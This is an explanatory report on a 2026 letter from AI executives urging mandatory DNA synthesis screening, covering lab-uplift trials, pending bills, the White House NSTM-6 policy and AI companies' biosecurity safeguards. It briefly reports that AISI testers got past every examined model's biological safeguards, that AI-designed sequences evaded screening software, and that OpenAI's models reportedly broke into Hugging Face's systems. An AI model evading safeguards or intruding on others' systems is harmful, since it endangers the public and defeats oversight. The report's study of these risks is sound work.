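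The trial was too small to rule out that AI gives beginners substantial help with the whole sequence. The researchers planned it on the assumption that about 19 percent of people would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Both rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial was still informative because specialists had expected more. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat when they saw the results.

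The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, whose co-founders signed the letter, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each organization had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial. The main result was not a dramatic finding that either the companies or Sentinel Bio could advertise.

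Other laboratory evidence is more limited. Anthropic ran a trial with eight people and found no uplift. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied ten people and saw results that tended to favor AI. Both groups were too small to settle the question. AISI also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, a finding highlighted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Showing uplift, however, requires a comparison with people working without the model, since more than half of Active Site's internet-only group learned to grow cells. AISI said in 2025 that it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results.

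### How high scores and a small effect can both be true

Beginners can fail to get good advice that a model is able to give. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although most questions on the virology test depend on an image. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

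Long tasks also make improvements in individual steps harder to detect. Suppose a beginner has a 40 percent chance of success at each of three steps, and AI raises it to 50 percent. The chance of completing all three rises from about 6 percent to about 13 percent. In groups the size of Active Site's, about five people would finish without AI and nine or ten with it, a difference that could easily come from luck.

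The models also gave bad advice, which became clearer in November 2026 when SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks. One core task required people to choose DNA pieces on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI completed it. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that only 29 used a combination and method in their last attempt that could have worked.

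The laboratory success rate among people who made the right choices on the computer could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29). This is an upper estimate because the people who chose badly might also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect, but how much larger is unknown because a beginner still has to receive correct advice and be able to use it.

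The rest of the disagreement concerns what scientists call tacit knowledge, skills people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Skeptics regard it as a barrier that a chatbot can't remove. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) answer that the term covers very different abilities. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Active Site's trial partly supports them, because beginners did better at growing cells than the researchers had expected, even without AI. It also supports the skeptics, because only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

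Conditions in the trial differed from those an attacker would face, and some of the differences made the work easier. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified certain tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps into one continuous project. An attacker would have to arrange all of this and would also have to obtain the DNA, which is where screening comes in. The trial therefore says nothing about how well screening works. (AI may affect that barrier too: in 2025 a Microsoft team that included Eric Horvitz, one of the signers, found that some AI-designed sequences passed the software that providers use for screening.)

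Other differences made the participants' work harder. They could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do. The METR article concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The cards cover newer models than the independent trials do, but developers choose the tests and decide what to disclose. Few of the tests involve a laboratory.

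Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a written exercise for biologists with doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The result suggests that AI can help people who already know the subject, a group most independent trials have not examined. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, notes that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

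OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, contains a more reassuring result. The company invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without its usual restrictions, to see whether simple, open-ended requests would produce dangerous new ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Because the test was about inventing new threats, it has little bearing on whether the model could help someone reproduce a known one, which is closer to what the signers fear and to what Active Site tested.

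OpenAI also had the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work, including designing the experiment, handling samples and recovering from mistakes. The company said it had not yet decided what result would count as concerning, so outsiders can't use the exercise to judge whether the model is safe.

Reflection AI tested Beam, a model that anyone can download, in a small trial without a laboratory and found no material uplift. Active Site's much larger trial showed that a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The finding also applies only to Beam, so it does not contradict the results for more capable models.

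Records of how people use the models also provide evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Because the users were scientists, the cases do not show that beginners had overcome the knowledge barrier, but they are a further reason to study what AI does for trained users.

### The rarity of biological attacks

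Biological agents account for 0.02 percent of historical terrorist attacks, according to a medical study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The best-known American case, the 2001 letter attacks, killed five people. The FBI attributed the attacks to a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who would not have needed a chatbot to explain the work or a DNA company to supply the material.

This record is a good reason to doubt that an attack is likely in any given year. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if the knowledge barrier fell, because that barrier may be one reason attacks have been so rare. Donoughe told Chow that a number of people had tried to make biological weapons and had failed largely for lack of expertise. An average over past attacks is also little help in estimating how large the worst one could be, since a disease that spreads between people could do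 far more damage than a bomb.

Forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. No one can check this judgment against past cases. The forecasters expected risk to rise much more slowly than beginners' success, which is reasonable because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, time and the intention to kill.

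### Whether "genuinely mixed" was fair

In June 2026, the signers fairly described the evidence about present-day threats. AISI and Zhang and colleagues had found that AI greatly improved beginners' work at a computer, while the larger Active Site trial had found no significant difference in completing the core laboratory tasks. This evidence was strong enough to support the signers' claim of "a real possibility" that the barrier would erode, but not a claim that AI had already made biological weapons accessible to beginners.

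As of December 2026, the phrase still describes the direct evidence accurately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also calls the findings on laboratory uplift mixed, and the Active Site trial is still the main test of beginners doing lab work. But the case for concern is stronger than it was in June. The most reassuring result came from models that are now more than a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the failure to errors that newer models no longer make. The METR article proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and a second with current models would do more to settle the question than more test scores would.

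## What the proposed laws require and how far they have got

By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the law that the letter's signers wanted. A Senate bill from January 2026 would meet most of their requests, but neither chamber had passed it. In July the House passed a different bill, which would not require any company to screen. The White House issued binding rules in November, but they apply only to people and institutions that take federal money for life sciences research.

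### The Senate bill

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, sponsor S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on January 29, 2026, four months before the letter.

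The duties would fall on "covered providers", meaning companies or individuals that make synthetic nucleic acids and sell them to people in the United States, and those that make or resell synthesis equipment, including benchtop synthesizers. The seller's location doesn't matter, so a company in Shenzhen that ships DNA to Boston would have to comply, while a Boston company that sold only to foreign customers would not. The definition lists resellers of equipment but not companies that resell DNA made by someone else.

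The bill leaves most of the detail to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have one year after enactment to write regulations with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Providers would have to check orders against an official list of sequences of concern, verify customers' identities and confirm that they have a legitimate purpose. Commerce would draw up the list after consulting other agencies, industry and academics. The public could propose additions, and Commerce could use a fast procedure to add newly discovered dangers provisionally. Commerce would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

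Providers would also send information about suspicious orders to a shared system, because a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into pieces and order each from a different company. No single provider would see enough to worry about. The Commerce Department or an independent organization would run the system, which would have to protect customers' privacy.

For companies that already screen, the biggest change would be the testing. The IGSC did not require its members to be retested after they joined, but Commerce would have to set up audits and, at random intervals, adversarial tests, in which someone tries to get a dangerous order past the provider. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before it lost its certification. Anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from providers that comply.

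The Attorney General could sue a provider that broke the rules or gave false information. A court could order it to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, with both limits rising with inflation. The bill doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each bad order or to the whole case. The enforcement clause also cites a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist, an error the committee could easily correct. A large provider could pay $750,000 without much difficulty, and losing every customer with a federal grant would probably hurt it more.

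Several provisions would reduce the burden, though small companies would not be exempt. Providers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. For clearly harmless products, they could skip the customer check but not the sequence check. The Commerce Department would also advise providers that asked about an ambiguous result.

The signers asked for recordkeeping in the title of their letter, but S. 3741 does not require it. Commerce would probably make providers store some records, since an auditor could hardly check old orders without them, but it could choose a short retention period. The signers also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill would replace voluntary federal guidance, but it has no clause that overrides state law.

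The bill does not mention artificial intelligence either, although it refers to the growing ability to design new sequences. This fits the signers' statement that a person can support screening without holding any particular view of AI.

S. 3741 also goes well beyond DNA orders. The White House science office would have 90 days to review all federal oversight of biological risks and draw up a plan to improve it. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists treat this review as the bill's main attraction. They call the deadline ambitious but justified, and complain that the government has spent half a century patching problems as they arose. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader strategy.

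### The bill that the House passed

H.R. 3029, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), is much narrower and would place no duty on anyone who sells DNA. It would direct NIST to research how well screening works, how to secure databases of dangerous sequences, and how providers can prove that their systems work as they should. NIST would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, and would report their findings to Congress within 18 months of their first meeting. The bill would authorize $5 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2031.

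The House passed the bill on July 20, 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, told colleagues that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* also promoted it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without new federal mandates". Babin was recommending the bill partly because it lacked the mandates the signers had asked for.

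The bill could still help them, because a mandate will work only if the government can tell good screening from bad. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable tests, a mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value. According to BillTrack50, the Senate received H.R. 3029 on July 21 and referred it to the Commerce Committee. The committee also has S. 3741, so it could combine the two bills.

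### The later House bill and the states

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced H.R. 10197 on August 31, almost three months after the letter. The Congressional Record gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. At the start of September, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, on the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup, showed no committee activity.

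NTI treats H.R. 10197 as the House's counterpart to S. 3741 and wants their sponsors to merge them. The law NTI prefers would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, and would apply to their sales to foreign customers. Commerce would write the rules within a year, as in S. 3741, and NIST would test screening software, including against sequences designed by AI.

On November 12, NTI called on lawmakers to enact the merged bill early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. The signers had asked for a law "this session". Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs. The most plausible remaining route in 2026 was the annual defense bill, to which members often attach stalled measures in December, but NTI's target suggests that it wasn't counting on this.

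Congress has not passed a mandate, despite support from both parties. Mehta and Hopkins blame partisan conflict, disputes between committees over jurisdiction, and a general fall in the number of bills Congress enacts. Jurisdiction could be a particular problem for the House bills, which fall under two different committees.

The signers also asked states to consider their own requirements. Two bills that would require screening were already before state legislatures. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced A3283 in New York in January 2025, and Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in California on February 11, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins listed AB 1864 as a bill in October 2026, but they had last checked the legislature's page in June, so their list doesn't show whether the bill later passed or failed. California also has a narrower 2022 statute on gene synthesis and the state's public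 universities.

### What the White House policy requires

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Unlike S. 3741, which would regulate sellers directly, it requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

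To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that NIST has verified, according to NTI. A nucleotide is a single unit of DNA or RNA, and a gene typically has a thousand or more, so the rule covers orders much shorter than a gene. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the period IGSC members already use.

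NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework that NSTM-6 replaces, providers only attested that they followed the rules. The new policy also requires the screening software to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

NSTM-6 is stricter about benchtop synthesizers than the 2024 framework, which covered their sale. It requires the machines themselves to block any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with a limited exception for offline use. However, the rules cover only new machines, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article based on reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories,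 but doesn't require it.

The penalties apply to recipients of federal money. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against it, and a major university could lose far more under that law than the $750,000 penalty in S. 3741. The White House is phasing the policy in over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

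The policy does not cover people without federal funding. About a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure understates the gap that matters to the signers, because they worry about people with little training who want to make a weapon, and those people would have no federal funding to lose.

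The policy could still affect private buyers indirectly. A supplier that serves both universities and private buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt, who signed the letter, told *Science* he hoped companies would do so. But nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to seek certification.

NSTM-6 is also easier to undo than a law, because a later president can revise it, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. NIST has to carry out its duties under it only if it has the money. Drew Endy, another signer, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. H.R. 3029 would authorize some money for similar work, but Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

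| What the signers asked for | S. 3741 | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on every seller of DNA or RNA | Covers companies that make it and sell to people in the US, wherever they are | Covers only suppliers that want federally funded customers |
| The same checks for makers of benchtop machines | Yes, and for resellers of the machines | Yes, for new machines, which must refuse unauthorized jobs |
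| Checks on what customers order | Yes, against a Commerce list; no minimum length | Yes, for orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Checks on who the customers are | Yes, with an exemption for clearly harmless products | Yes |
| Records of orders | No explicit duty | At least eight years |
| One national standard | One federal standard, but no clause overriding state law | One standard, for federally funded purchases only |
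| A law passed this session | Not passed by mid-November 2026 | An executive policy, not a law |

S. 3741 is closer to the letter on who must screen, which is the letter's main request. NSTM-6, the only one of the two in force, is closer on recordkeeping.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of mandatory screening argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the cost could burden small companies, according to the business news site Quartz, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

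The point about definitions is valid, but providers that screen orders already make these judgments themselves. Under S. 3741, the Commerce Department would make them once, in public, and providers could ask for help with doubtful cases. The disagreement would remain, but companies would know what the law required of them.

More seriously, any list can go out of date. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade screening against a list. They favor standards that measure whether software can recognize what a sequence does, even when the sequence is new. S. 3741 would direct NIST to develop models that predict function from sequence, but providers' legal duty would still depend on the list.

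Esvelt objects to the length threshold. He told *Science* that an attacker could order many pieces of fewer than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them together. Lowering the threshold would force staff to review more innocent orders, because a very short piece is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. The shared system in S. 3741 would address the problem more directly by looking for pieces that belong together across companies. Its success would depend on what information Commerce required providers to send.

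A stronger concern is the effect on small companies. Large providers have already paid for software and expert staff, so a mandate would cost them little extra and could shut out new competitors. Mehta and Hopkins, who favor a mandate, acknowledge this risk. They propose encouraging a competitive market in screening services, so that small providers can buy screening instead of building their own. Faster review for universities and the exemption for harmless products would also help. Still, a startup would face the same audits and maximum damages as the largest company, and Commerce could do more for small firms when it writes the rules.

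American law also has limited power over companies abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Their count is much higher than IFP's, which covers only gene-length DNA. They say many providers lack screening because their governments have not yet addressed the subject, rather than because anyone opposes it.

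Mehta and Hopkins reply that foreign companies want American customers. Any company selling to the United States would have to meet American requirements, which they think could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, well above the American share of purchases. That would require companies to apply the same checks to customers elsewhere. Many might, because running two systems is inconvenient, but a provider that doesn't sell to Americans would have no reason to change. The European Union is considering its own mandate, which could cover some of those providers, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

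Gronvall points out another limit of screening, which is that people can alter a pathogen in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She wants the government to spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. This is a good argument against relying on screening alone. It counts against a mandate only if the mandate takes money or attention from those other measures, and most of the cost of screening falls on providers and their customers, not the government.

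### How much the letter changed

NSTM-6 came out five months after the letter, but it originated in Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, a deadline the office missed by 15 months. The order also called for stronger enforcement and for ways to extend screening to research without federal funding. The signers were therefore supporting a demand that the president had already made.

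The 50-nucleotide threshold predates the letter. The 2024 framework would have first set the threshold at 200 nucleotides, then lowered it to 50 on October 13, 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Trump's order interrupted that plan, and the lower threshold will arrive when NSTM-6 takes full effect, about a year later than the Biden administration intended.

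The letter may have influenced the timing of the overdue policy. On June 24, 2026, three weeks after the letter came out, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote about AI and the trade in synthetic nucleic acids to Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office and the official responsible for the policy. Ossoff's message names the four AI companies and quotes the signers' warning about knowledge barriers (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). This is evidence that people in Washington noticed the letter, but not that Kratsios acted sooner because of it.

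Representatives Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick introduced H.R. 3029 in the House in April 2025, more than a year before the letter, though the version that went to the floor is dated June 9, six days after it. McCormick had also co-sponsored a bill with the same name in 2024. Only Babin and Salinas spoke about H.R. 3029 on the floor, and neither mentioned the letter. Salinas did mention AI systems that design sequences, as well as Twist Bioscience, which has operations in her district.

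The letter is more likely to have directly influenced H.R. 10197, because its sponsors introduced that bill after the letter. But S. 3741 had lacked a House counterpart since January, and interest in the subject was already growing. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, compared with 18 since 2022, all before the AI executives signed. Their count includes reports and letters as well as bills, so it measures attention more than progress.

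## How the companies acted before and after the letter

In the months before the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic fought in public over election money, legal liability and military work, so it was a surprise that Altman and Amodei both signed it. But the two rivals had been signing joint statements about AI risk since 2023, and they signed more later in 2026. The companies were also worried about biological misuse before the letter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards against it in 2025, and after the letter all three backed at least one bill to make DNA screening compulsory.

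### The disputes of early 2026

Anthropic and the president of OpenAI backed opposing sides of the argument over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules and campaigns against strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards.

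Leading the Future picked Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress, as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Bores also introduced A3283, the New York bill on DNA screening. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was therefore helping to fund a campaign against a legislator who had introduced the kind of state bill that OpenAI's chief executive would soon encourage. Brockman gave the money personally, and the campaign was about AI law, so his donation doesn't show that OpenAI opposed screening.

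In April 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for very large harms, including the use of a model to create a biological weapon. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. By June OpenAI's position had changed. Its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues against "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

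The most bitter dispute concerned the military. In February the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's assurances as "safety theater" in a message to staff. After the message leaked, he apologized for its tone. Altman said OpenAI had the same two limits and that the government should not punish Anthropic for insisting on them.

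The companies were real rivals, and they disagreed partly about regulation. But the first two disputes were about rules and liability that would apply to the companies themselves. The letter covered neither, so Altman and Amodei could both sign it without settling their disagreements.

### What the rivals had already signed, and what they signed next

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had already signed a public statement together in May 2023. The one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Horvitz of Microsoft also signed it.

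Scientists issued the 2024 statement on protein design, which included a promise to buy DNA only from providers that screen. More than 90 had signed when it appeared, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, according to OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*. David Baker, who helped bring the group together, also signed the 2026 letter. He had already made its central argument in 2024, saying that a designer must have DNA made before a protein designed on a computer can be produced, and that this step "is the appropriate place to regulate".

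On August 27, 2026, less than three months after the DNA letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined more than 100 technology and financial organizations in a letter on defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* connects that letter to several recent breaches, including a July breach in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The Next Web described its terms in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

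| Date | Statement | Who took part | What it asked, and of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Horvitz and hundreds of others | Asked the world in general to treat the risk as a priority |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two others | The companies promised to test their own models, including for biological risks |
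| March 2024 | Commitments on AI and protein design | More than 90 scientists at first, including Arnold; Baker helped to organize it | The scientists made promises about their own work, including where they buy DNA |
| June 2026 | The letter on DNA screening | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Wang and 122 others | Asked Congress and the states to place duties on DNA providers and makers of synthesizers |
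| August 2026 | Letter on cyber defense | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations | Asked businesses, governments and AI companies to fix weaknesses and help defenders |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among ten companies, but not Google or Meta | The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents |

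Joint statements about severe risks were therefore not rare among these companies. They had made two in 2023, and by the end of 2026 they had made another three within six months. OpenAI signs letters on other subjects as well. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, mentions one in favor of open models. (Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

The June 2026 DNA letter is the only entry in the table in which the rivals, as a group, asked lawmakers to make something compulsory, and the law they asked for would apply to another industry. It's also the only entry in which companies that would have to obey the new law joined them. The entries on the AI companies' own behavior, from 2023 and November 2026, are voluntary.

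The signers called the letter "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds", which covers everyone on the list, not just the AI companies. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI companies rarely agree, because none of the other statements in the table brought AI executives together with DNA manufacturers, critics of risky virus research, a libertarian economist and a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

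Later events made agreement among the AI companies look less exceptional. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Altman and Amodei were among those calling for it. Slowing down would be a far greater sacrifice for the companies than DNA screening, since it concerns how fast they build their main product. It also met resistance sooner. By September 16 an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), was reporting a split in the technology industry over the idea.

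### Safeguards on the models

OODA Loop notes that Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large biological attacks. Because warnings are easy to give, the measures companies apply to their own products are better evidence of whether they take the risk seriously.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but applied the protections as a precaution. OpenAI made much the same decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level in the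 company's tests of weapons knowledge.

The best-known protection is a filter that works separately from the model. At Anthropic, programs called classifiers scan conversations as they happen and stop any answer that enters a narrow set of dangerous topics. OpenAI uses a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower model to check whether the answer would give prohibited help. It can also suspend users who keep trying to get that help. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, because a thief who copied these numbers could run the model without any filter.

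The filters use computing power and sometimes block biologists with legitimate questions, who may then switch to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted these drawbacks about a year before the letter and before they had proof of danger, which is better evidence of concern than signing it.

AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A beginner would probably need longer, but could copy a published method. No company can apply such filters to a model that users download and run on their own machines.

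By 2026 companies were also giving different users different levels of access. In April OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program for developers it trusts. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from June, explains that an institution must show it has the expertise and internal controls to use the stronger capabilities responsibly. OpenAI then limits who may use them, monitors the work, and can narrow or withdraw access. The approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful.

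OpenAI vets buyers much as DNA providers do. Both accept that the same product can serve a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, and they try to tell them apart by looking at the buyer. But OpenAI chooses its own criteria, and no outside body tests whether it applies them well.

OpenAI's action plan is mainly about using AI to strengthen defenses. Its five actions cover access for trusted institutions, medical treatments, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measurement. OpenAI mentions DNA screening once, as an example of what a broader defense would include, and does not commit to any specific work on it.

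Google DeepMind published a comparable program, *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), on July 16, six weeks after the letter. It sets out a four-step process for Gemini and the company's other models. Staff work out how somebody might misuse a model, test whether it could help them, build in protections, and monitor what happens afterward. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs also listed more than 15 partnerships from the previous 12 months with governments, biosecurity groups and researchers. Much of the program, like OpenAI's, concerns defense, such as cheaper detection of new outbreaks and faster vaccine design.

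Microsoft and Meta published frameworks in February 2025 that include biological weapons among the dangers they test for. Meta wrote that it would not release a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack unless it could first reduce the risk. Each of the five companies sets its own threshold and decides whether its models have reached it, unless a law requires otherwise.

### Work on DNA screening itself

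Microsoft and Google have tried to improve the screening that the letter would make compulsory. Microsoft started first. Its researchers found that some AI-designed sequences could pass the providers' software, and they worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing the result in October 2025.

Because the data would help both defenders and attackers, the researchers then gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), run by Piers Millett. Scientists must apply for the data, and those approved sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement permanently. Of all the companies' actions, this arrangement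 is the most directly connected to DNA orders, and it came eight months before Horvitz and Suleyman signed the letter.

Google DeepMind is adapting its SynthID technology to biology. SynthID puts a hidden mark in images, text and other material that Google's AI models generate, so that software can later identify it. If a model designed a protein or a stretch of DNA, the sequence would carry the mark, and a provider could check for it when an order came in.

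Such a mark could help with new designs that don't resemble anything on a list of known dangers. The provider would know that an AI model had produced the sequence, which might justify a closer look. But the mark wouldn't show whether the sequence was harmful, and many harmless orders will soon come from AI tools too. The method would also miss designs from models whose makers don't use it. An attacker might be able to remove the mark by changing parts of the sequence, although the changes could also stop the protein from working. The mark helps only if providers screen their orders, so it would be more useful if screening were mandatory.

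### OpenAI's proposal for vetting AI models

The letter contains no duties for AI developers, but OpenAI proposed some in a separate blueprint dated June 2, the day before the letter came out. Under OpenAI's plan, before their public release, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests some models by voluntary agreement.

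OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first, with permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified government computers and data. Evaluations would become compulsory once the office has enough expertise. CAISI would examine what a model can do, including in biology, and how well its safeguards work. Developers would also have to pay for yearly audits, report serious incidents, protect their models' weights and submit to regular assessments by certified outside experts.

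Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* calls the plan more stringent than the executive order on AI that President Trump had just issued. That is accurate, because the order relied on voluntary cooperation. But OpenAI's plan also limited the government's powers. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for instance because it was understaffed, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The blueprint sets no date by which CAISI must be ready, so the compulsory evaluations might not begin for years. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

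This is a lighter duty than the one Altman's letter proposes for DNA companies, which would have to establish that a customer was legitimate before shipping a sequence of concern. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model after an unfavorable evaluation, as long as it published the findings and explained its response. One argument for the difference is that DNA companies have a tested routine for checking orders, while experts still disagree about how to measure the danger of a model. Still, a company that wanted equally strict rules for itself would have given CAISI the power to block a release.

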